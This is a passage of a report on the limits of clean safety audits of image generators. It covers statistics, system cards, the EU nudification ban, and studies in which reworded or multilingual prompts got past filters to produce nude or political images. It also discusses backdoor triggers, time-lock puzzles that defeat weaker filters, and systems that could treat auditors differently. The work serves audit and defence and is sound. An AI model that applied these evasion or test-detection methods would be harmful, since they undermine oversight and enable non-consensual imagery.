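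An imperfect judge raises the limit because the auditors notice a violation only if the judge flags it. They therefore have to divide the limit by the judge's recall. The limit rises from 0.3 to 0.43 per cent with a recall of 0.70, and to about 3.7 per cent with the recall of 0.08 that the RISE team measured for NudeNet.

If an audit flags no images at all, the judge may not have been working. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless images should flag about ten in 1,000, so if it flags none, the auditors should check it. They can do this by mixing known violations into the images it receives.

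The weakest assumption is often that the tests are independent. Auditors may produce 1,000 prompts by writing 20 templates and filling each one with 50 names or settings. If all the prompts from a template pass or fail together, the audit contains only 20 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 per cent.

Templates may not be as uniform as that. If a weak template fails for only a tenth of its prompts, 50 tries will almost always expose it. The audit still allows up to 14 per cent of templates to be weak, but the limit on the overall failure rate falls to about 1.4 per cent. Auditors can't tell from a clean audit which description is right, because every result is the same. They need an earlier test that did find failures, to see whether those failures came in clusters.

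The problems can also combine. Suppose the judge detects violations from only 8 per cent of templates and always misses those from the rest. Even if every request produced a violation, the judge would have a 19 per cent chance of flagging nothing, so the audit would put no limit on the failure rate.

| What is true of 1,000 clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Random sample, independent results, perfect judge | 0.3% |
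| Judge with a recall of 0.70 | 0.43% |
| Judge with a recall of 0.08 | 3.7% |
| 5% of real requests are of a kind nobody tested | 5.3% |
| 20 templates, each passing or failing as a whole | 14% |
| The same 20 templates, with a judge that recognises violations from only 8% of them | None |

If all 2,160 requests in Larkfield's main test of Tidy were independent, a clean result would give a limit of 0.14 per cent. If the three repeats of each combination always agreed, there would be 720 independent tests and the limit would be 0.42 per cent. If success depended only on the photograph, perhaps because the output filter works badly on dark or blurred pictures, there would be 12 independent tests and the limit would be 22 per cent. Lowering that last limit would require more volunteers, because repeating the requests more often would hardly help.

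### Claims that a clean audit supports

An audit that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for requests like those tested. It can also show that a known fault has gone. When Larkfield's auditors retested the original request for the company's logo, it succeeded in none of 60 attempts, down from 41 of 60. That result would be almost impossible by chance if the fault were unchanged. The new failure rate has an upper limit of 4.9 per cent, but only for that wording.

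A clean audit can also help show that one system is safer than another, provided both get the same requests, number of tries and quality of judging. Suppose one generator fails on none of 1,000 requests and another fails on ten. If the two were equally safe and the failures independent, the chance that all ten would come from the second would be about one in 1,000. With three failures instead of ten, the chance would be one in eight, which is too high to conclude that the first is safer. Two clean audits of equal size give both systems the same upper limit on the failure rate, so they can't show which is safer.

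An upper limit on the failure rate also sets a minimum on the average number of requests an attack needs. If no more than 0.3 per cent of requests succeed, an attacker who keeps sending similar ones will need at least 334 on average. At five cents an image, that is about $17. To show that such an attack costs at least a certain amount, auditors have to spend roughly three times that amount on tests that produce no failures. The attacker's actual costs may be higher if the company closes accounts after repeated refusals, or lower if it doesn't charge for requests it blocks.

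A clean result from a few human testers supports only a weak claim, even after many hours of work. Larkfield's two free testers each work for five days, as long as the assumed attacker has, so they count as two trials of that attacker. If neither finds a violation, the formula with n = 2 gives an upper limit of 78 per cent on the share of similar attackers who would succeed. Bringing the limit below 5 per cent would take 59 testers, none of whom found a violation.

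If the Larkfield audit were clean, its report could make the first of these claims but not the second.

| Supported by the evidence | Overclaimed |
|---|---|
| "Tidy 4.1 produced no violations in 720 combinations of photograph, instruction and language, each tried three times through the API on the standard setting in January 2027, so the failure rate for similar requests has a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.42 per cent, if the combinations are independent and the judges missed nothing." | "Independent testing has confirmed that Tidy cannot be used to make nude or sexual images of real people." |

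The sentence that the audit supports is awkward, and a marketing department would want to shorten it. The department could safely move the dates and settings to a footnote, but if it dropped "similar requests" or the two conditions at the end, the sentence would overstate what the auditors found.

### What OpenAI and Google publish about their image models

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 gives failure rates in nine categories for two versions of the model and for Images 2.0, with statistical tests of the differences. But it doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't directly calculate an upper limit on the failure rates.

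The missing numbers matter most for extremism, where both new versions have a failure rate of 0.00 per cent. The other percentages in that category fit a test of 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. For example, the 2.56 per cent for Images 2.0 would be one failure in 39. Zero failures in 39 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 7.4 per cent, even if the results were independent and the judge perfect, so the two decimal places make the result look more precise than it is.

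The failure rates for sexual content are also consistent with a test of 193 prompts. Sunburst, one of the two new versions, would then have failed once, a rate of 0.52 per cent with an upper limit of about 2.4 per cent, and Images 2.0 would have failed four times. The card reports that none of the differences in failure rates is statistically significant, but with so few failures even a fourfold improvement could not have reached significance. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the new model is no worse in a given category.

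| What a reader needs to know | What the Images 2.5 card reports |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts, and tries for each | Neither |
| Where the prompts came from | OpenAI designed them to produce violations. The card doesn't give their languages or say how many involved uploaded photographs or long conversations. |
| How well the judge worked | The labels are automated and "may contain errors", but the card gives no error rates. |
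| Which safeguard stopped a request | One combined figure for all blocked requests |
| How the new version compares with the old one | Rates for both on the same test set, with significance tests |
| How far the results apply | Only to a fixed set of hostile prompts and the configurations tested |

Some of these details would be easy to add, since OpenAI's own card for Images 2.0 gave the number of test images and separate results for the prompt and image layers. The newer card mentions a shift from checking images against a list of prohibited content to judging whether an image would do real harm. If that changed what counted as a failure, it may help explain why Images 2.0 scored worse in September than in April. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a still newer card, for Images 2.6.

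Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for Nano Banana 2, describes some tests in words, as "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" that helped to improve the model and inform decisions. Readers can tell from this that testing took place, but not what would have counted as a failure or how often one occurred.

An older card, Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, reports that Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3, or better, in tests for violence, hate and sexual content. Readers can't turn this into a failure rate without knowing Imagen 3's. The card also reports that specialists outside the development team wrote and ran a separate set of safety tests. This was a useful precaution because, although the specialists still worked for Google, they had less reason to avoid tests that might embarrass the developers.

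Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for a related model that isn't an image generator, goes further. It says that people reviewed the content flagged by automated tests, and that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. It also says that the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, but that result is informative only to readers who know the thresholds. Google may have good reason not to publish every detail of its child safety test, but it could still publish the size of the test and the failure rate it tolerates.

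Google DeepMind says in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) that its model cards are meant to provide essential information, including on safety performance, and may change over time. Auditors should therefore save a dated copy of any card they cite. The cards describe particular models, and the company's *Model cards* page lists a newer card for Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026.

### What the EU ban asks of general image generators

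The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that make sexual images of children.

The ban can also apply to general image generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the European Union's AI Act, prohibits companies from offering a generator in the EU if two conditions are both met. First, producing such images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the generator lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent these images reliably and to correct misuse that the company observes or others report.

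An explanatory passage in the regulation says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Companies must also account for foreseeable ways around them. The passage suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and acting on complaints.

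The ban is narrower than many companies' own rules. For adults, it covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Larkfield's rule also prohibits putting someone in swimwear, so a test of Tidy could find many violations of the company's rule and none of the ban. The ban would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026, but it could cover the full nudity that AI Forensics obtained from Grok's website and app. Auditors who want to provide evidence about the ban should separately count the images it may cover.

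Test results are useful evidence of a breach, particularly when auditors have repeated each request. A single nude image might be a rare accident, but if the same plain request produces one 40 times out of 60 on the ordinary product, the outcome is reproducible, and the company will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are reliable.

Showing compliance is harder, and a clean audit can be only part of the evidence. Article 5, which contains the ban, sets no maximum failure rate, so a company can't claim to have passed by pointing to an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 300 of every 100,000 requests to undress someone would succeed. The company would also need a comparison with similar products, because whether its safeguards match the state of the art depends on what other companies do. Only its records of complaints and repairs can show whether it has met its duty to correct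 misuse reported after launch.

Under the regulation, corrective measures for open-weight models should be reasonable given how the company released the model. Companies and regulators may therefore disagree about what a developer must do after people have downloaded it. They may also disagree about whether switching off a separate filter is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, an audit of the model with its filter on would miss the most important question, which is what the model generates with the filter off.

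The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

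The ban allows some testing. It doesn't cover tests on an adult who has explicitly consented to the edit, or on a computer-generated face that resembles no identifiable person. For images of children, the European Union accepts red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. The regulation doesn't create that defence, so auditors in a country without one are no better protected than before.

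### The dispute over red-teaming as assurance

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research on them. They found significant questions about the role of red-teaming in regulation and its relation to red-teaming in computer security. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private to make their products safer, but they argue that presenting it as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

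The objection is strongest when a company announces that experts red-teamed its generator but doesn't describe their methods or results. The announcement would read the same whether the experts found nothing, found faults the company fixed, or found faults it ignored.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red-teamers acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red-teaming works, and respond with practical lessons and case studies from more than 100 of the company's products. They describe its purpose as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which benchmarks of a model alone can't do. Their experience is good evidence that red teams find faults that matter, but much weaker evidence about products in which a team found nothing, because a list of discoveries doesn't show how many faults the team missed.

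Majumdar and colleagues accept part of the criticism but blame how companies use red-teaming. They call it "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, prioritizes them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They would also start much earlier, by asking whether a product needs AI at all and what it must never do. They would continue monitoring after release because no test can anticipate every problem. On this view, red-teaming is worthwhile if it changes the product, even if it can't certify that the result is safe.

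Feffer and colleagues and their critics therefore disagree less than the phrase "security theater" suggests. Readers can learn from a violation however the testers found it, but to learn anything from an absence of violations, they need to know how hard the testers tried and how likely they were to succeed. Red-teaming is a good way to improve an image generator, but a company that cites it as evidence of safety should give the public more detail than one that uses it to find bugs.

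Companies could supply some of that detail by testing the red team. Larkfield, for example, could secretly weaken ten safeguards on a private copy of Tidy and see how many the testers found. If they found nine, a clean result on the real product would be fairly good evidence that it had no similar weaknesses. If they found only two, Larkfield would do better to hire other testers before publishing anything.

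## What an audit without failures leaves open

In November 2025, Choi, Seo and colleagues sent ChatGPT 240 plain English requests for realistic pictures of real politicians in inflammatory scenes, such as holding a terrorist group's flag (*PC2*, 2026). ChatGPT blocked all 240. A program then reworded the same requests, and up to 86 per cent of the new versions produced the prohibited picture.

### Plain requests and reworded ones

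The program described the people and symbols indirectly and mixed several languages, which made the scene as a whole harder for the filters to recognise. The researchers tested it on ChatGPT's website with three chat models, all of which made images with GPT Image 1. An attempt counted as a success only if a human judge recognised both the politician and the intended scene.

| Chat model | Plain requests | Cruder version of the program | Full program |
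|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 27.92% | 86.25% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25.42% | 68.33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 31.67% | 76.25% |

If the 240 tests were independent, zero failures give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 1.2 per cent on the failure rate. If the results depended only on which of 36 public figures the request named, the limit would be 8 per cent. Both limits apply only to plain English requests, because the tests included no reworded ones. A million blocked plain requests would lower the limit to 0.0003 per cent without changing how often reworded requests succeed.

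The success rates are a little uncertain. The judges agreed closely on 20 trial images (kappa of 0.84), but only one person judged each image in the main test. Some successes needed a follow-up message, and the researchers tuned the program partly on the systems they attacked. These choices might account for some of the successes, but not for a gap between zero and 68 per cent or more.

A plain audit would have gone very differently on Google's Nano Banana Pro, which produced a picture for 76.67 per cent of the unaltered requests, though Google may have allowed some of these pictures. Midjourney did not support 17 of the 36 public figures, and the original Nano Banana did not support 14. If an auditor recorded those cases as safe, the reason might be that the model could not draw the person, and the next version might be able to.

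Choi and colleagues also tested a defence with two layers. The first translates each request into a single suitable language before the filter checks it, which cut the success rate with GPT-4o to 18.33 per cent, or 44 of the 240 requests. The second, an image checker with written instructions about political scenes, caught 16 of the 44 resulting pictures, leaving 28, or 11.67 per cent of the requests.

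With its standard instructions, the checker caught only 33 of 207 pictures from the attack, and it described one Nazi salute as a person waving. With the new instructions, it caught 99 and wrongly flagged one of 207 harmless pictures.

A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 11.67 per cent of the time, because the researchers tested the defence on requests that the program had written before the defence existed, whereas an attacker who met the new filters would adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adapted attacks to get past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

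### When the attack is too weak

Auditors who do use attacks can still find no failures if they choose the wrong one. Choi and colleagues tried an older method, DACA, on the 121 requests that involved objects or gestures, and it never succeeded. It could get a picture past the filters only by making the politician anonymous, and such a picture breaks no rule about politicians. Two other older methods succeeded 5 and 8 per cent of the time.

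Kharlapenko and colleagues also got zeros on DALL·E 3 when they reran SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, three attacks that had worked on older open models. RISE succeeded on the same system, so those zeros didn't mean it was safe. The team also tried 2,048 released prompts from another method, DREAM. An automated judge found violations for 0.8 per cent of them on DALL·E 3 and for none on GPT-Image-2, though RISE succeeded on that system too.

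The table shows what an auditor could have calculated from each zero, treating the tests as independent and the judge as perfect.

| System | Test that found nothing | 95% upper limit | Success rate of a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 240 plain requests | 1.2% | 86.25% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 121 requests reworded by DACA | 2.4% | 87.60% |
| DALL·E 3 | About 200 prompts attacked with SneakyPrompt | 1.5% | 13.33% |
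| GPT-Image-2 | 2,048 prompts released with DREAM | 0.15% | 3.27% |

RISE's rates are higher than a casual attacker would achieve, but they still show that a limit from one attack doesn't apply to another. The DREAM test was the largest of the four and gave the lowest limit, yet RISE's rate on the same system was more than 20 times that limit.

Success on an older model shows that the attack software runs properly, but not that it is strong enough for a better-defended system. Kharlapenko and colleagues demonstrated this on a local image generator by changing only the score at which its output filter blocked a picture. They trained two attack programs against a lenient setting, where 13.0 and 8.3 per cent of the resulting images were violations. Against a strict setting, neither program produced any violations. RISE, which searched the strict system directly, succeeded with an average of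 4.75 per cent of prompts over three runs, according to the same automated judge. The strict filter was an improvement, but an auditor who had only the two trained programs would have wrongly concluded that it blocked every violation.

The team calls its reruns "best effort". It used public code where it could and otherwise worked from the published descriptions, but some of the methods depend on private training data or carefully chosen starting prompts. For PGJ it also replaced the language model that rewrites the prompts, because the original now refuses. The methods' inventors might have got better results, and White Circle, which employs the team, benefits if RISE looks stronger than its rivals. But most outside auditors who rerun a published attack also have only the public code, perhaps a substitute language model, and none of the private material, so the attack may score zero because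 of those missing pieces.

### New versions, old results

A newer version of a generator isn't always safer than the one auditors tested. White Circle later tested successors to two of the models in its study. EURweb, an entertainment news site that credits the website Startup Fortune, reported the success rates for nudity.

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
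| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

The earlier figures match those in the paper that Kharlapenko and colleagues posted in September, which doesn't cover the newer models. *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson that draws on Ars Technica, confirms that White Circle found both newer systems much easier to get past, but gives no rates. Neither article reports how many prompts the company used or whether people confirmed every violation.

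If the new tests were as large as the old ones, with about 500 prompts per model, chance would be very unlikely to explain either gap. The newer models may also have been given a harder test. The RISE paper notes that strategies found on one system can be starting points for a search on another, but neither article says whether White Circle reused strategies this way.

Nobody has established the cause. According to Watson, White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that companies put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards for Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with some additions. That is consistent with a more capable model behind similar filters, but also with other explanations.

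OpenAI's own test gave weak evidence of the opposite, since Sunburst, the other version of Images 2.5, did slightly better than Images 2.0. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts covering nine categories, while White Circle searched for nudity with a method that adapts to each model. Both findings can be true, because a generator can improve on fixed prompts and still get worse against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

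Even these tests concern an older product, since OpenAI has released Images 2.6. The filters of another model, Nano Banana Pro, may have changed without a new version number. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie trade complains that the model suddenly began rejecting ordinary product pictures after months of useful work. One complaint doesn't prove that Google changed a filter, but it is a good reason to repeat any earlier count of wrongful refusals.

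Auditors can't prevent this, but they can write an expiry condition into the report. Larkfield's report could state that the results lapse when the company changes Tidy's image model, filters or moderation settings, and include a short test for the company to run after each change. A failure would show that the old result no longer holds, but a pass would show much less, for the same reasons as any other clean result.

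### Hidden triggers

Some failures are so well hidden that no practical number of requests would reveal them. One example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Suppose a generator dropped its safeguards whenever a request contained a secret string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so an auditor who sent a million requests a day would need almost 390,000 years to try them all.

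Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyze this problem mathematically in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their proofs concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, as an output filter sorts pictures into allowed and blocked. A dishonest developer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the fine detail of a picture contains a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Even an auditor who could send any input to both the original classifier and the altered one couldn't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

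This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing power and that the auditor has only black-box access. Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check. The paper also proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the complete network and its training data. But that proof covers only certain simple kinds of network, not the large ones in current image generators, and it also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

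The theorem shows that black-box tests can't rule out a backdoor, however many an auditor runs. Assurance has to come from other evidence, such as who trained each component, on what data, and who could alter it afterwards. The theorem is not evidence that any particular product has a backdoor, since somebody would have to plant one, such as a dishonest employee or the supplier of a ready-made filter.

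Researchers have planted simpler backdoors in real image models. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) altered Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that a single unusual character in the prompt made the model follow a hidden description or add a chosen feature to the image. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes, and the model worked normally on prompts without the character. Such backdoors are a particular concern for open-weight models, because people often download components from strangers.

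Auditors who can look inside the model have a better chance of finding a trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that triggers disturb a model's attention maps, the numbers that link each word to parts of the picture. Their detector scored 88.9 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it examines prompts one at a time, so it can recognise a trigger only after somebody has typed it. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a service in daily use than for an audit, where testers may never type the trigger.

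### Filters with less computing power than the model

A company wants its prompt filter to be fast and cheap, because the filter has to check every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

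The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cannot be solved in less than a set amount of computing time. An attacker hides a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Without solving the puzzle, the filter cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so it has to block both or allow both.

The result depends on three assumptions: such puzzles exist, the filter has less computing time than the model, and the model will solve the puzzle and act on what it finds. Cryptographers widely accept the first, and the second holds for many real products. The third is more restrictive, because the theorem shows only that such models are possible. An image model that only turns an embedding into a picture can't solve puzzles. The theorem is more relevant to products in which a chat model reasons about the request before drawing, as in the "thinking" mode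 of Images 2.0.

There is some evidence that the imbalance matters in practice. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, exploited it to get prohibited text from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok. The political pictures may be a milder example of the same imbalance, since ChatGPT's filters failed to piece together a scene that the rest of the system could interpret and draw.

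A company can block every request its filter can't interpret, but this would also turn away many honest users, especially those who write in little-used languages. It can instead have the main model judge each request, which costs more, or rely more on the output filter. Ball and colleagues prove that output filtering is also infeasible in one setting, but a filter for pictures has an advantage over one for text. A picture usually can't harm anyone unless people can see what it shows, so the content can't stay locked in a puzzle. The filter still has to recognise that content, which the checker that mistook a Nazi salute for a wave failed to do.

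The comparison between the filter and the model is worth recording in an audit. If a company upgrades the model but keeps the old prompt filter, the gap between them grows, and the clean result from before the upgrade becomes weaker evidence.

### Whether auditors get the same system as everyone else

A clean audit is informative only if the auditors tested the same system the public uses. In 2015, American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. An image company could likewise identify auditors by their accounts, their internet addresses or their use of prompts from a published benchmark, and apply stricter filters to their requests.

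There is no well-known case of an image company doing this, but AI companies have sometimes submitted special versions of their models for testing. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a public chatbot ranking. It was different from the version people could download.

Auditors can also get a different system from other users even when the company doesn't intend to deceive them. Companies try out new filters on some of their users, and rules may vary by country. After Grok's owner introduced measures against pornographic content for British users in October, an auditor in London could have found a safeguard that users elsewhere didn't have.

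The simplest check is to test from accounts that the company can't identify. Larkfield knows which accounts belong to its auditors, because it has promised not to close them. It could also agree to let other testers repeat 300 of the requests from ordinary accounts without telling it which accounts they are using. If Tidy failed on 2 per cent of requests from ordinary customers, those 300 requests would have a 99.8 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. If it failed on 0.2 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent. Identity checks make secret accounts harder to open, which is one reason auditors need the company's permission in advance.

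Auditors can also compare what two accounts receive. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected text from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and compared it with text from Meta's original files. In 11 cases, the difference was too large to be due to chance. The services may have had ordinary reasons, such as compressing the model to save money. An image auditor without the original files could still compare refusal rates, response times and pictures from a known account and a secret one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that such tests have trouble detecting subtle changes or a substitute model used only some of the time.

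Stronger checks need the company's help.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model and filter files, published before the audit | The company didn't alter those files afterwards | The server may have been running other files |
| Signed statement from a secure chip | Which software was running when it handled a request | Auditors have to trust the chip's maker and examine all the software around the model |
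| Zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a calculation without revealing the data behind it | A particular model produced a particular result, with its weights still secret | Takes far more computing than making the picture |

These checks work best together with the others. For example, a secure chip could confirm that auditors and customers use identical software, but someone would still have to read that software to check whether it contains an instruction to treat certain accounts differently.

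### Open copies, other products and shared pictures

An audit of a hosted service doesn't cover copies of the model that people run themselves without the service's filters. Even if the company hasn't released the weights, someone whose request is blocked can use another company's open model, such as one of the photo editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face. An audit can therefore be right that one generator showed no failures while the same pictures remain easy to make by other means.

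A clean result for one product may not even apply to the same company's other products. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports tests of 16 models. In their consumer apps, ChatGPT and a generator called Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents for children, but they made them through their APIs. An audit of either app alone could have missed this failure. AI or Not sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it gains from alarming results, and its headline is misleading because 92 per cent is the share of test attempts that worked (69 of 75), not the share of models. The tests averaged fewer than five attempts per model, too few to give a good estimate of how often each one fails. But a single success through the API is enough to show that the app's refusal didn't protect the whole system.

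Audits also stop when the image appears, while much of the harm comes later. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) describes a Google study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. It found that much of the sexual material people make with AI without the subject's permission ends up in direct messages or private cloud storage, where others are unlikely to detect it. Of those who admitted making AI nudes, 20 per cent said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. The study concluded that compulsory safeguards could deter some of this. That seems plausible for people acting on a whim, who may give up after one refusal, but less so for a blackmailer who can keep trying for days.

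A failure rate can't measure these harms, because one picture that reaches everyone at a school may do more damage than 100 that their maker deletes. It also can't show how much illegal material is in circulation. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, about 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. Better detection could explain part of that rise, and the total doesn't show which generators made the images. To learn what happens after a picture leaves the product, a company or regulator would need other evidence, such as victims' complaints, reports from schools and the police, and records of how quickly websites remove the images.
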